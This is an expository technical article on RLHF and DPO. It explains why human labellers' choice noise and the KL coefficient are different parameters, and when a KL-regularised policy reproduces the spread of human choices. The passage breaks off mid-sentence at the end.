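# Human choice noise and the KL coefficient in preference fine-tuning: why they are different parameters

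## The two parameters and the letters used for them

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. People read two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the developer uses those labels to make the preferred kind of response more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a scoring function, the reward model, to the labels and then trains the language model to score well on it. Researchers often use the same letter for two different numbers in this procedure. Both act like temperatures, in that each affects how sharply probability concentrates on the highest-scoring options. One describes how noisily people choose when they label. The other is the KL coefficient, which the developer picks to limit how far the model moves from its starting point.

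If 80 per cent of the labels for a prompt favour response A over response B, the odds in favour of A are 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. An even split would give log-odds of zero. Under the standard model, the log-odds reflect both how much better A is and how carefully the labellers read.

### The noisy chooser

The standard model starts from utility, meaning how good a response is for a person, on a scale whose differences have meaning. Write u(A) and u(B) for the utilities of the two responses. A perfectly reliable person would pick the response with the higher utility every time. Real people misread and get tired, so the model lets them err, and it makes costly errors rarer than cheap ones. It assumes a logit chooser: someone who picks each option with probability proportional to exp(h × utility), where exp is the exponential function and h, the choice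 precision, is a number from zero upwards. With two options,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(h × u(A)) / [exp(h × u(A)) + exp(h × u(B))].

Dividing by the probability of the opposite choice and taking logarithms gives a simpler statement:

log-odds of A over B = h × [u(A) − u(B)].

This two-option case is the Bradley-Terry model, with h × u as each response's score. In the example, the right-hand side equals 1.386.

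At h = 0, utility has no influence and the person chooses at random. As h grows without limit, the probability that the person picks the better option approaches 1, however small the difference in utility. The inverse, 1/h, is the human noise temperature. If a labeller picks the better of two responses 90 per cent of the time, the odds are 9 to 1. Doubling the noise temperature halves h and therefore the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. The odds fall to 3 to 1, so the labeller picks the better response 75 per cent of the time.

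The exponential form assumes a particular distribution of human error. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive it by supposing that a person perceives each utility with a random error and picks the option that looks best at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities take the logit form, and the size of the errors is proportional to 1/h. Other error distributions give different curves. The survey also describes a variant in which the labeller follows the formula nine times in ten and otherwise answers at random, so the share of correct labels never exceeds 95 per cent, however large the gap in utility.

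Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the paired-comparison form of the model in 1952, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces one of its central identities further back, to Ernst Zermelo. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the many-option form from the axiom that the odds of choosing one item over another should not depend on what else is on offer. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey later brought the same kind of error into game theory with quantal response equilibrium, in which every player chooses noisily and holds correct beliefs about how the others choose. A labeller comparing two responses has no opponent, so only the one-person form matters here. Its logit version is the logit chooser, which machine-learning papers usually call "Boltzmann-rational".

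### What the labels reveal about utility

A developer who fits a reward model observes choices and never utilities. The usual loss function, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in full, gives each response a score r and adjusts the scores until the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the labels as well as it can. No h appears in it. The predicted log-odds are simply r(A) − r(B), and leaving h out amounts to setting it at 1, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out. With enough labels from identical logit choosers, and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, the predicted log-odds settle at the true ones:

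r(A) − r(B) = h × [u(A) − u(B)].

The fitted reward therefore equals h × utility, plus a constant for each prompt. (If the labellers differ in what they value, the fit returns some aggregate of them.)

The constant is harmless, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, the policy that the next stage of training aims for. The scale is a bigger problem. A log-odds of 1.386 fits equally well a labeller with h = 1 and a utility gap of 1.386, one with h = 2 and a gap of 0.693, or a careless one with h = 0.5 and a gap of 2.772. More labels of the same kind will not separate these cases, because h and the gap enter the formula only as a product.

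In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) trained models on simulated labels that favoured a biased answer over the correct one three times out of four. They put an explicit precision into the reward loss and tried fixed values from 0.1 to 1. In an ideal fit, a fixed precision changes only the scale of the reward, so the fitted gaps are ten times as large at 0.1 as at 1, but the ranking of the responses is the same. On the larger of their two datasets, the trained model gave the correct answer about 1.7 per cent of the time at every fixed value. That agrees with the algebra, although a difference would be hard to detect when the models are almost always wrong. Accuracy rose to 67.6 per cent when the researchers used information from outside the labels to vary the precision from label to label. They set it low wherever a separate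 language model judged the chosen answer to be biased.

Measuring h itself requires knowing the utilities already. Ghosal and colleagues meet this requirement by giving people a reward function, asking them to answer as if it were their own, and finding the precision that makes their answers most probable. In simulated navigation tasks, this calibration worked almost as well as knowing the true precision, and it clearly beat the default of 1 when the simulated person was very noisy. Overestimating h was more harmful than underestimating it, because assuming a high precision means treating every mistake as strong evidence about the reward. The simulations used small grid worlds with simple rewards, and a person's precision on an assigned reward may not carry over to judging essays or medical advice.

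A convention can also fix the scale. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, require all utilities to lie between 0 and 1. On that scale, a precision of 5 means that people choose a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 about 99.3 per cent of the time. Fixing the scale gives h a definite meaning, but someone still has to measure its value.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

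With the reward model in hand, the developer turns to the language model, which researchers in this field call the policy. Hold one prompt fixed. Let y stand for any possible response and r(y) for its fitted reward. Let ref(y) be the probability of y under the reference policy, meaning the model before preference training, and let π(y) be its probability under the policy in training. The now-standard objective, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied to GPT-2, is to choose π so as to maximise

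(average of r(y) over responses drawn from π) − κ × KL(π, ref).

KL(π, ref) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y)/ref(y)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient κ is a positive number that sets how heavily each unit of divergence is penalized, so a larger κ keeps the model closer to where it started. One reason for the penalty is that the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what the labellers saw.

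The objective has an exact solution, the KL-tilted policy. Call it q:

q(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/κ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/κ) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a few lines. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = κ × log[q(y)/ref(y)] + κ × log Z. Put this expression for r(y) into the objective. The two terms containing log ref(y) cancel, and what remains is

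κ × log Z − κ × KL(π, q).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals q, so q is the unique best policy. Rafailov and colleagues give an equivalent derivation, which assumes that the policy can take any form. A real network trained with a real algorithm reaches q only approximately.

In the example, the fitted reward gap is 1.386. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the same labels produce a different tilted policy at each value of κ. At κ = 2 the exponent is 0.693, and the tilted policy's odds of choosing A over B are 2 to 1. At κ = 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent for A. At κ = 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the odds exceed a million to one.

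As κ approaches zero, the policy concentrates its probability on the highest-scoring response, and as κ grows, it returns to the reference policy. The analogy with the human chooser fails at large κ, because a person with very low precision picks uniformly, while the reference policy reflects the model's earlier training and is rarely uniform. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, notes that a response with zero probability under the reference policy has zero probability at every κ.

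### A fact about people and a setting

Substituting h × utility for the fitted reward puts both parameters into one line:

log[q(A)/q(B)] = log[ref(A)/ref(B)] + (h/κ) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Only the ratio h/κ appears. Doubling the precision of the labellers and halving the KL coefficient have the same effect on the ideal policy, so a sharply peaked policy might come from careful labellers or from a light penalty, and the policy alone cannot settle which. This makes the two parameters easy to confuse. (Whether the policy ever chooses exactly as the labellers did depends on κ and on the reference policy.)

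The two parameters still refer to different things. Choice precision, h, belongs to the labelling stage and would exist even if nobody trained a model. It can change with the labellers, their instructions or the kind of question they answer. Evidence for its value comes from studying people, and without that evidence any value is an assumption about them. Agreement rates give a rough impression of the noise. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on about 60 per cent of four-way comparisons and with their hired labellers on only 38 to 46 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. These rates don't measure h directly, because they also depend on how close the responses are in quality and whether people want the same thing.

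Developers choose the KL coefficient. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), the researchers write that they chose theirs "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a divergence they thought reasonable, and used 0.02 for most runs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a search over coefficients using human ratings of the finished model. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both did badly, and the best were around 0.01 to 0.02. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted κ during training, raising it when the divergence exceeded a target and lowering it when the divergence fell short. Their update rule uses the measured divergence and the target, but no information about the labellers.

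The best κ can also change while the source of the labels stays the same. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained its reward models on preferences from GPT-4. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance fell steeply as κ shrank, while a 70-billion-parameter one tolerated smaller values and did better at them, probably because a larger reward model remains more reliable under hard optimisation. Part of the shift could also be a change of units, if the two models' scores have different spreads.

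κ has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward, so a coefficient of 0.02 may be a much heavier or lighter penalty in one pipeline than in another. Ziegler and colleagues rescale the fitted reward to a variance of 1 before they train the policy. If labellers who were twice as precise had doubled every fitted reward, this step would cancel the doubling, and h would drop out of the policy's formula.

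### The letters in the literature

The Greek letter β causes most of the confusion between the two parameters. It stands for human precision in some papers, the KL coefficient in others, and the inverse of the KL coefficient in still others.

| Work | Human choice precision (h) | KL coefficient (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | β | no KL penalty |
| Gölz and colleagues | β, under the name "temperature" | no coefficient in the main analysis; τ is an upper limit on the divergence |
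| Rafailov and colleagues | no letter, fixed at 1 | β, described as a "temperature" in their code |
| Halpern and colleagues | no letter, fixed at 1 | 1/β, so that β is an "inverse temperature" |
| Horter and colleagues | β | "beta" in the list of training settings |

The paper in the last row uses β for both parameters. Horter and colleagues use it for human precision throughout their argument and in the reward loss, where it varies between 0 and 1. The "beta" of 0.04 that an appendix lists for the later training stage is the KL coefficient.

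Other letters are also used inconsistently. Kang writes the penalty weight as 1/η, while *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) writes it as η. Gölz and colleagues use τ for the limit on the divergence, but *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses τ for the KL coefficient and also calls that coefficient a temperature.

The word "temperature" is also used inconsistently. A higher temperature ordinarily means more randomness, so 1/h is a temperature, and so is κ, since raising it weakens the reward's influence. Gölz and colleagues instead call h the temperature, although the choosers in their model become more reliable as h rises. Language models also have a sampling temperature, separate from both h and κ, which rescales the probabilities of the next word when the model generates text. The appendix of Horter and colleagues lists a sampling temperature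 of 0.7 beside the KL coefficient of 0.04.

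## When a KL-regularised policy chooses exactly like a noisy human

A logit chooser and a KL-tilted policy both pick responses with probabilities that involve an exponential of utility, so a trained policy could in principle reproduce a person's choices exactly, including the mistakes. Some researchers want training to do this, and others regard the KL coefficient only as a control on how far the model moves from the reference policy. On either view, whether the two match depends on the reference policy, the KL coefficient and the units of the reward.

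Suppose a logit chooser of precision h could choose from all possible responses to a prompt. The probability of picking response y would be

p(y) = exp(h × u(y)) / S,

where S is the sum of exp(h × u) over all the responses. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call a policy preference matching if it gives every response this probability.

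### A uniform reference and a coefficient of 1

Recall the tilted policy's log-odds between two responses, A and B:

log[q(A)/q(B)] = log[ref(A)/ref(B)] + (h/κ) × [u(A) − u(B)].

The human's log-odds are h × [u(A) − u(B)]. A uniform reference gives every response the same probability, so the first term on the right is zero. If κ is also 1, the remaining term equals the human's log-odds. This holds for every pair, and both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the policy and the human choose each response with the same probability.

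At any other κ, if the reference is uniform, the policy's odds are the human's odds raised to the power 1/κ. The table shows how often the policy picks A, given that it picks either A or B, for a pair where 80 per cent of the labels favour A.

| κ | Odds for A, uniform reference | Share for A, uniform reference | Share for A, reference favours B by 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
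| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999% | 99.9996% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same power rule and puts the usual range of κ at 0.01 to 0.1, which means powers of 10 to 100. With a uniform reference, even a 51 to 49 split becomes about 60 to 40 at κ = 0.1 and 98 to 2 at κ = 0.01.

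A uniform reference is hard to use because almost every string of words is gibberish, and it gives each of those strings the same weight as a sensible one. Xiao and colleagues trained two models on an objective equivalent to κ = 1 with a uniform reference. The smaller one, OPT-1.3B, stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity, which is low for natural text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 with an ordinary reference. Llama-2-7B did better, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48, but some of its answers just repeated a single word. The researchers suspect that the reward model, which was trained on sensible responses, scored meaningless ones too highly.

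### Which reward the coefficient multiplies

The matching coefficient of 1 applies to the fitted reward, where one unit of reward is one unit of log-odds in the labels. If a developer instead knew the true utilities and optimised them directly, the policy would be proportional to ref(y) × exp(u(y)/coefficient). With a uniform reference, it would match the human when the coefficient equalled the human noise temperature, 1/h.

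Setting κ = 1/h when the policy is trained on the fitted reward counts the human noise twice. The fitted reward is already h × utility, and dividing it by 1/h multiplies it by h again, so the policy's log-odds become h² × [u(A) − u(B)].

If h = 2 and the utility difference is 0.5, the human's log-odds are 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the human picks the better option 73 per cent of the time. With a uniform reference and κ = 1/h = 0.5, the policy's log-odds are 4 × 0.5 = 2, so it picks the better option 88 per cent of the time. For labellers with h below 1, the error is in the opposite direction. With h = 0.5 and a utility difference of 2, the human picks the better option 73 per cent of the time, but a policy trained at κ = 1/h = 2 picks it only 62 per cent of the time.

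Multiplying the reward and the KL coefficient by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states for complete responses. Moving from utility to fitted reward multiplies the reward by h, so the coefficient has to go from 1/h to 1. A developer using the fitted reward can therefore match human choices without knowing h. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) uses separate symbols for the annotators' noise scale and the KL coefficient, and shows that only the ratio of the coefficient to the noise scale affects how well a policy fits the comparisons. Under a uniform reference, the policy matches human choices when that ratio is 1.

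Any later rescaling of the reward changes the matching κ again. If the fitted rewards have a standard deviation of 3 and the developer standardises them by dividing by 3, the matching κ falls to 1/3. Errors in the reward model can have a similar effect. Xiao and colleagues note that reward models tend to overfit the comparisons they are trained on, and that κ can correct for this. If overfitting had doubled every reward gap, κ = 2 would restore the human's odds. So κ = 1 gives a match only if the reward model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that people prefer A about 80 per cent of the time when the predicted probability is 80 per cent.

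### References that are not uniform

The fitted reward is the logarithm of p(y) plus a constant, as Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, prove. Substituting it into the tilted policy gives

q(y) ∝ ref(y) × p(y)^(1/κ),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The researchers checked this formula in a one-dimensional simulation. They started from a broad bell curve as the reference and trained it on a synthetic chooser's comparisons at κ = 1, 4 and 16. For training they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same ideal optimum and skips the separate reward model. Each learned distribution followed the predicted curve. Even at κ = 1 the result was the product of the reference and p, and not p itself.

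The general condition for a match comes from setting q equal to p and solving for the reference:

ref(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 − 1/κ), or equivalently ref(y) ∝ exp((1 − 1/κ) × h × u(y)).

This condition is both necessary and sufficient. If the policy matches p(y), dividing p(y) by p(y)^(1/κ) gives this reference. Conversely, multiplying a reference of this form by p(y)^(1/κ) gives p(y).

At κ = 1 the exponent is zero, so the reference has to be uniform. Above 1, the reference has to favour better responses already, though less sharply than the labellers do. Below 1 the exponent is negative, so the reference has to favour worse responses. At κ = 0.1 the exponent is −9, and for a pair that people split 80 to 20, the reference would have to make the less popular response 262,144 times as likely as the other. Nobody would start fine-tuning from such a model, so an exact match is impractical within the usual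 range of κ.

Xiao and colleagues state without qualification that standard KL-regularised training does not match preferences. Their theorem concerns penalties that must produce a match for every reward function, which a KL penalty does only with κ = 1 and a uniform reference. A reference that fits one particular reward function is an exception to their statement, but a developer would need to know the rewards beforehand to construct it.

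The case in which the reference is itself a logit chooser is easier to picture. Let its precision be g, so that ref(y) ∝ exp(g × u(y)). Multiplying by exp((h/κ) × u(y)) adds the exponents, and the trained policy is a logit chooser of precision

g + h/κ.

The policy matches the labellers when g + h/κ = h, which means κ = h/(h − g). With h = 2 and g = 1, κ = 2. If g is at least h, no finite κ works, because the policy starts out at least as precise as the labellers and any training on the reward makes it more precise. Earlier training usually teaches a model to favour good responses somewhat, and κ = 1 overshoots the labellers' precision to the same extent.

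The same sum describes repeated training. Some developers reset the reference to the newly trained policy and then train again on the same reward. Each round adds another h/κ. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the equivalent result that k rounds at one coefficient have the same optimum as a single round at that coefficient divided by k. Ten rounds at κ = 1 from a uniform start therefore end at the million-to-one odds in the bottom row of the table. In the paper's experiments, the two procedures reached similar scores on the reward model, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets, which the formula for the optimum cannot explain.

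A match is also possible with an ordinary reference model if the labels are produced differently. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) has a model answer a prompt, then revise its answer to follow a user's instruction, and always labels the revision as preferred. If the two answers are independent draws, the odds that A is the revision and B the original, rather than the reverse, are revised(A) × original(B) to revised(B) × original(A), where revised and original are the distributions of revised and original answers. The implied reward is therefore log[revised(y)/original(y)]. With the original model as the reference and κ = 1, the original probabilities cancel and training returns the distribution of revised answers exactly. At κ = 2 it returns the geometric mean of the two distributions, and below 1 it sharpens the revised one.

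Dumoulin and colleagues describe a human counterpart, in which annotators judge only how much a response improves on what the base model would have produced. These annotators divide the reference distribution out of their labels, and training multiplies it back in. Training therefore recovers the distribution the annotators have in mind, which differs from the rate at which they choose each response. Annotators who simply compare two answers on their merits do not divide out the reference.

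### One pair at a time

For a single pair, a developer can often find a κ that works. Let H be the human's log-odds for the preferred response and R the reference's log-odds for the same response. The policy matches on that pair when R + H/κ = H, so

κ = H / (H − R).

The matching κ is positive and finite whenever R is smaller than H. For example, suppose people split 80 to 20 on each of several response pairs. The matching κ is 0.5 if the reference favours the less popular response by 4 to 1, 1 if it gives both responses equal probability, and 2 if it favours the popular response by 2 to 1. If the reference favours the popular response by 4 to 1 or more, no positive, finite κ gives a match.

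A training run has to use the same κ for every pair. At κ = 0.5, the policy favours the popular response by 32 to 1, or 97 per cent, in the pair that needed κ = 2. At κ = 2, it chooses the popular response only 33 per cent of the time in the pair that needed κ = 0.5, so it usually picks the response that most people reject. By the general condition, a single κ works for every pair only if they all have the same ratio R/H.

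Real reference models are far from meeting this condition. Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each of many prompts and compared their probabilities under the reference. With both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response usually had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that length partly explains this, because each extra token (a word or piece of a word) multiplies the response's probability by a number below 1. If one response has 20 more tokens than another and each extra token has probability one half, the longer response is about a million times less probable. If people prefer the longer response by 4 to 1, a κ of about 0.09 makes the policy match them, but if they prefer the shorter one by 4 to 1, no κ does.

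When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B at κ = 1 with its ordinary reference, the policy's pairwise probabilities diverged from the reward model's by an average of 2.23, where an exact match would give zero. The trained model's measured divergence from its reference was only 0.01, so its pairwise probabilities were still mostly those of the reference.

### A chooser with a default

People often lean towards one option before they examine any of them. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), model a person who doesn't know the payoffs of the options and can learn about them at a cost. The cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, with entropy as the measure of uncertainty. They prove that the best strategy leads to choice probabilities of the form

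P(i) ∝ w(i) × exp(v(i)/λ),

where v(i) is the true payoff of option i and λ is the price of a unit of information. The default weight w(i) is the probability of choosing option i on average, over all the situations that the person considers possible. When information is expensive, λ is large, and the choice depends more on the defaults and less on the payoffs.

This is the formula for the KL-tilted policy, with the default weights as the reference, the payoff as the reward and λ as the KL coefficient. The person's information cost equals λ times the average KL divergence between their choice probabilities in each situation and the default weights, so the two optimisation problems agree, and so do their solutions. The main difference is that a developer takes the reference as given, whereas the default weights are part of the person's own best strategy and change with λ and with prior beliefs.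 If the person has no way to tell the options apart beforehand, the weights are equal and the choices follow the plain logit rule with h = 1/λ.

Suppose a developer wants a policy that chooses like a person with defaults. If the developer optimised true utility with coefficient 1/h, the reference would have to be proportional to the default weights. Training on the person's labels changes the answer, because the labels already contain the defaults. Their log-odds are

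log[w(A)/w(B)] + h × [u(A) − u(B)],

so the fitted reward is log w(y) + h × u(y), plus a constant. With the default weights as the reference and κ = 1, the policy is proportional to w(y)² × exp(h × u(y)). The defaults enter once through the labels and once through the reference.

The effect can be large. Suppose the defaults favour B by 3 to 1 and the utilities alone favour A by 2 to 1. The person picks A with odds of 2 to 3, or 40 per cent of the time. The policy's odds are 2 to 9, so it picks A, the better response, 18 per cent of the time. A uniform reference at κ = 1 would reproduce the person's 40 per cent. Using the default weights as the reference would also do so if the developer first subtracted log w(y) from the fitted reward, but that requires measuring the defaults separately.

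How much this matters for actual labelling is an open question. If two responses appear in random order and look alike at first glance, the default weights should be equal and the problem disappears. It is more likely to arise when a visible feature, such as length or formatting, sways people before they read. The exact formula also depends on how the model measures information. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that with other information costs the choices can follow any of a broad family of random-utility models, of which the logit is one.

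### From labelled pairs to generated text

A labeller sees only two responses, while the policy draws from every possible text. Nobody could make the choice that p(y) describes, because nobody could read all the options, and a different set of options gives a different distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a procedure that draws n responses from the reference and picks one by a logit rule. As n grows, the output approaches the KL-tilted policy. If a person who chooses by a logit rule makes the final pick from a large batch, their choices therefore approximately follow the tilted policy at κ = 1, whatever the reference is.

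The paper's three-response example has reference probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, treated here as fitted rewards. A logit chooser who sees each response once picks the third, which is the best, 51 per cent of the time. A logit chooser who sees a large batch of samples picks it only 10 per cent of the time, because the batch contains few copies of it. The policy at κ = 1 matches the chooser who sees the batch.

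Extending pairwise choices to a larger set also relies on Luce's axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available (the independence of irrelevant alternatives). Duplicates are the standard counterexample. Someone who is indifferent between a bus and a train takes each half the time. If we add a second bus that differs only in colour, the logit rule predicts that this person will take the train only a third of the time. Text has many such duplicates. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B by 4 to 1, and B has ten equally good wordings while A has one. Under a uniform reference, the matching policy gives A a probability of only 4/14, or 29 per cent. Matějka and McKay show that their inattentive chooser treats known duplicates as a single option. They also show that adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which is impossible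 under a logit rule with fixed utilities.

The matching conditions apply to whole responses. Training code often works token by token, but this alone does not change the conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the reward usually arrives at the end of a response, while the KL penalties for its tokens add up to the penalty for the whole response. With a uniform reference, raising each response's probability to the power κ and renormalising would turn the trained policy back into p. Changing the sampling temperature is not equivalent, because it rescales and renormalises at every token, as Slocum and colleagues point out.

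Squaring the probabilities of whole responses can give a different result from squaring the probabilities of each token. Suppose a response begins with X or Y with equal probability, and X has two equally likely endings while Y has one. The three responses then have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Squaring these and renormalising raises the probability of the Y response to two thirds. Squaring and renormalising at each token leaves it at one half, because every choice between tokens is already even.

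Length causes a further difficulty when people judge whole responses. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a small language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, then used its sentence probabilities to simulate a logit chooser. The model generates long sentences, but the simulated chooser preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to those of 30 or more about 97 per cent of the time. This happened because there are far more possible long sentences than short ones, so each long sentence has a tiny probability. Adjusting the choice rule for length reduced the figure to about 5 per cent. A policy can therefore match a chooser on every pair of complete texts and still produce a mix of lengths that the pairwise choices would not suggest.

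Finally, an exact match requires a policy at the optimum, which real training only approximates. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) emphasises that a language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response. Common algorithms also optimise approximations to the KL objective. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) sets this aside to interpret the exact optimum as a Bayesian update of the reference.

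The shortfall can be large enough to reverse the expected effect of the coefficient. Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at 14 coefficients between 0.0005 and 0.3. At the exact optimum, a smaller coefficient would take the policy further from the reference. As the coefficient decreased, the measured divergence per token rose from 0.01 at 0.3 to about 1.0 at 0.0025, then fell to 0.04 at 0.0005. In DPO the coefficient also multiplies each training update, so at very small values the model barely moved. These runs used plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size during training, partly hide the effect, but it reappears when the coefficient is small enough.

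## The view that a trained model should reproduce the spread of human choices

Suppose 51 per cent of labellers prefer one response and 49 per cent prefer another. A model trained only to maximise the fitted reward would give the first response every time. Xiao and colleagues use this case to argue that training should aim at preference matching. In their view, the labels show how a population divides as well as which side is larger, so a model that always gives the majority's response misrepresents the people it learned from. Better labels would not fix this, because the training objective causes the distortion even when the reward model is perfect.

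Their practical example is a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, whose customers might split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. A model that always gave the majority answer would name the more popular dish in both cases, which weakens the example. The proportions matter more if the chain wants to know how many customers it would disappoint by serving only one dish.

Slocum and colleagues apply the argument to public opinion with an imagined survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four answers receive 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent. With a uniform reference and κ = 0.1, the KL-tilted policy would give the first answer about 99.996 per cent of the time. They argue that as more people get their information from language models, such answers could strengthen the dominant view at the expense of the others. They also argue that if people barely care which of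 two synonyms a sentence uses, a model should keep using both, but ordinary training makes it use one nearly all the time. The size of this effect depends on κ. At κ = 0.1, a 60 to 40 split becomes 98 to 2, but a near tie stays fairly even.

The case for this view is strongest when a model stands in for survey respondents. A simulated panel is supposed to reproduce the spread of answers that real respondents would give, so one that gives only the majority answer has failed, even if that answer is sensible.

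### An entropy term with a weight of 1

Xiao and colleagues start from the policy they want and work back to the objective that produces it. For a given prompt, r is a response's fitted reward and π is its probability under the policy. They look for a bonus R(π) that depends only on π, such that maximising the average of r + R(π) gives the matching policy.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. The marginal value of probability must therefore be the same for every response:

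r + R(π) + π × R′(π) = constant,

where R′ is the derivative of R. Under a matching policy, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π × R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The condition has to hold whatever the probabilities are, so both sides can be differentiated with respect to π. The result is what the researchers call the preference matching differential equation:

π × R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0.

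Its first two terms are the second derivative of π × R(π). Integrating twice and dividing by π gives the full set of solutions:

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

Neither constant affects the optimum. C₁ adds the same amount under every policy, and C₂/π averages to C₂ times the number of possible responses. Only −log π remains, and its average is the Shannon entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The matching objective is therefore

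(average fitted reward) + 1 × (entropy).

Reinforcement learning researchers have long added entropy bonuses to encourage exploration, but they tune the weight by trial and error, whereas the derivation here sets the weight to 1.

The KL penalty corresponds to R = −κ × log π + κ × log ref(y). At κ = 1 the first term is correct, but the second varies from response to response unless the reference is uniform. The researchers show that such a term is ruled out even when R can depend on the response, because only C₂ may then vary. The standard penalty therefore gives matching only for the special references described earlier. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't help. The reference still tilts the result, and most f-divergences would fail to reproduce the human probabilities even with a uniform reference and a coefficient of 1.

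The result depends on the logit form of human choice. Xiao and colleagues also offer a regulariser for choice models that replace the exponential with another increasing function. But their proof treats the normalising sum in the choice probabilities as an additive constant in the reward, which is true only for the exponential.

### Keeping the entropy term to plausible text

The plain entropy objective is the uniform-reference case that drove OPT-1.3B to a perplexity of about 2,344. To fix this, the researchers apply the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference policy reaches a threshold, and use the ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 for the rest. At the optimum, responses that reach the threshold have probability proportional to exp(r), and the others have probability proportional to ref(y) × exp(r). The policy therefore matches the fitted preferences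 among plausible responses, and the ref(y) factor keeps gibberish unlikely.

The thresholds in the experiments were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At most ten complete responses to a prompt can each have a probability of at least 0.1, and a hundred-word answer has a far lower probability. The code therefore presumably applies the threshold to each token. If so, the theorem about complete responses does not directly cover the experiments.

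The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B on a public dataset of human comparisons between assistant replies. They scored each model by its matching divergence, the average KL divergence between its pairwise probabilities and the reward model's. The table gives the figures for Llama-2-7B.

| κ | Standard KL training | Conditional method, best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 |
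| 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |

The conditional method does better in every row. The paper's main result for this model is the fall in divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 at κ = 1, though 1.57 is still far from a match.

Comparisons down a column are misleading because the target changes with κ. Xiao and colleagues divide the fitted reward by κ and use the result as the target reward. For a pair that people split 80 to 20, the target odds at κ = 0.1 are roughly a million to one. A policy with zero divergence at κ = 0.1 would reproduce those odds, not the labellers' choices. The lower figures in the top row are therefore not evidence that a small κ brings a model closer to people. Only the bottom row uses the fitted reward's own choice probabilities. The rescaling could correct for an overfitted reward model, but the researchers vary κ as a setting and do not estimate the correction from data.

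The same caution applies to their headline figure for OPT-1.3B, a fall from 1.16 to 0.68 at κ = 0.1. At κ = 1 the fall is smaller, from 1.17 to 0.89.

The method also had side effects. With Llama-2-7B at κ = 1 and the best threshold, the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254, close to what looks like the maximum length. One likely reason is that entropy adds up over tokens, so a longer response can earn a larger bonus. Although the objective was meant to preserve variety and improved the match on pairs, the measured entropy of the output fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The researchers suggest that training concentrated the model on text above the threshold.

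### Separate weights for variety and for the reference

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference policy and loosen its connection to variety. The KL divergence is the difference between two quantities:

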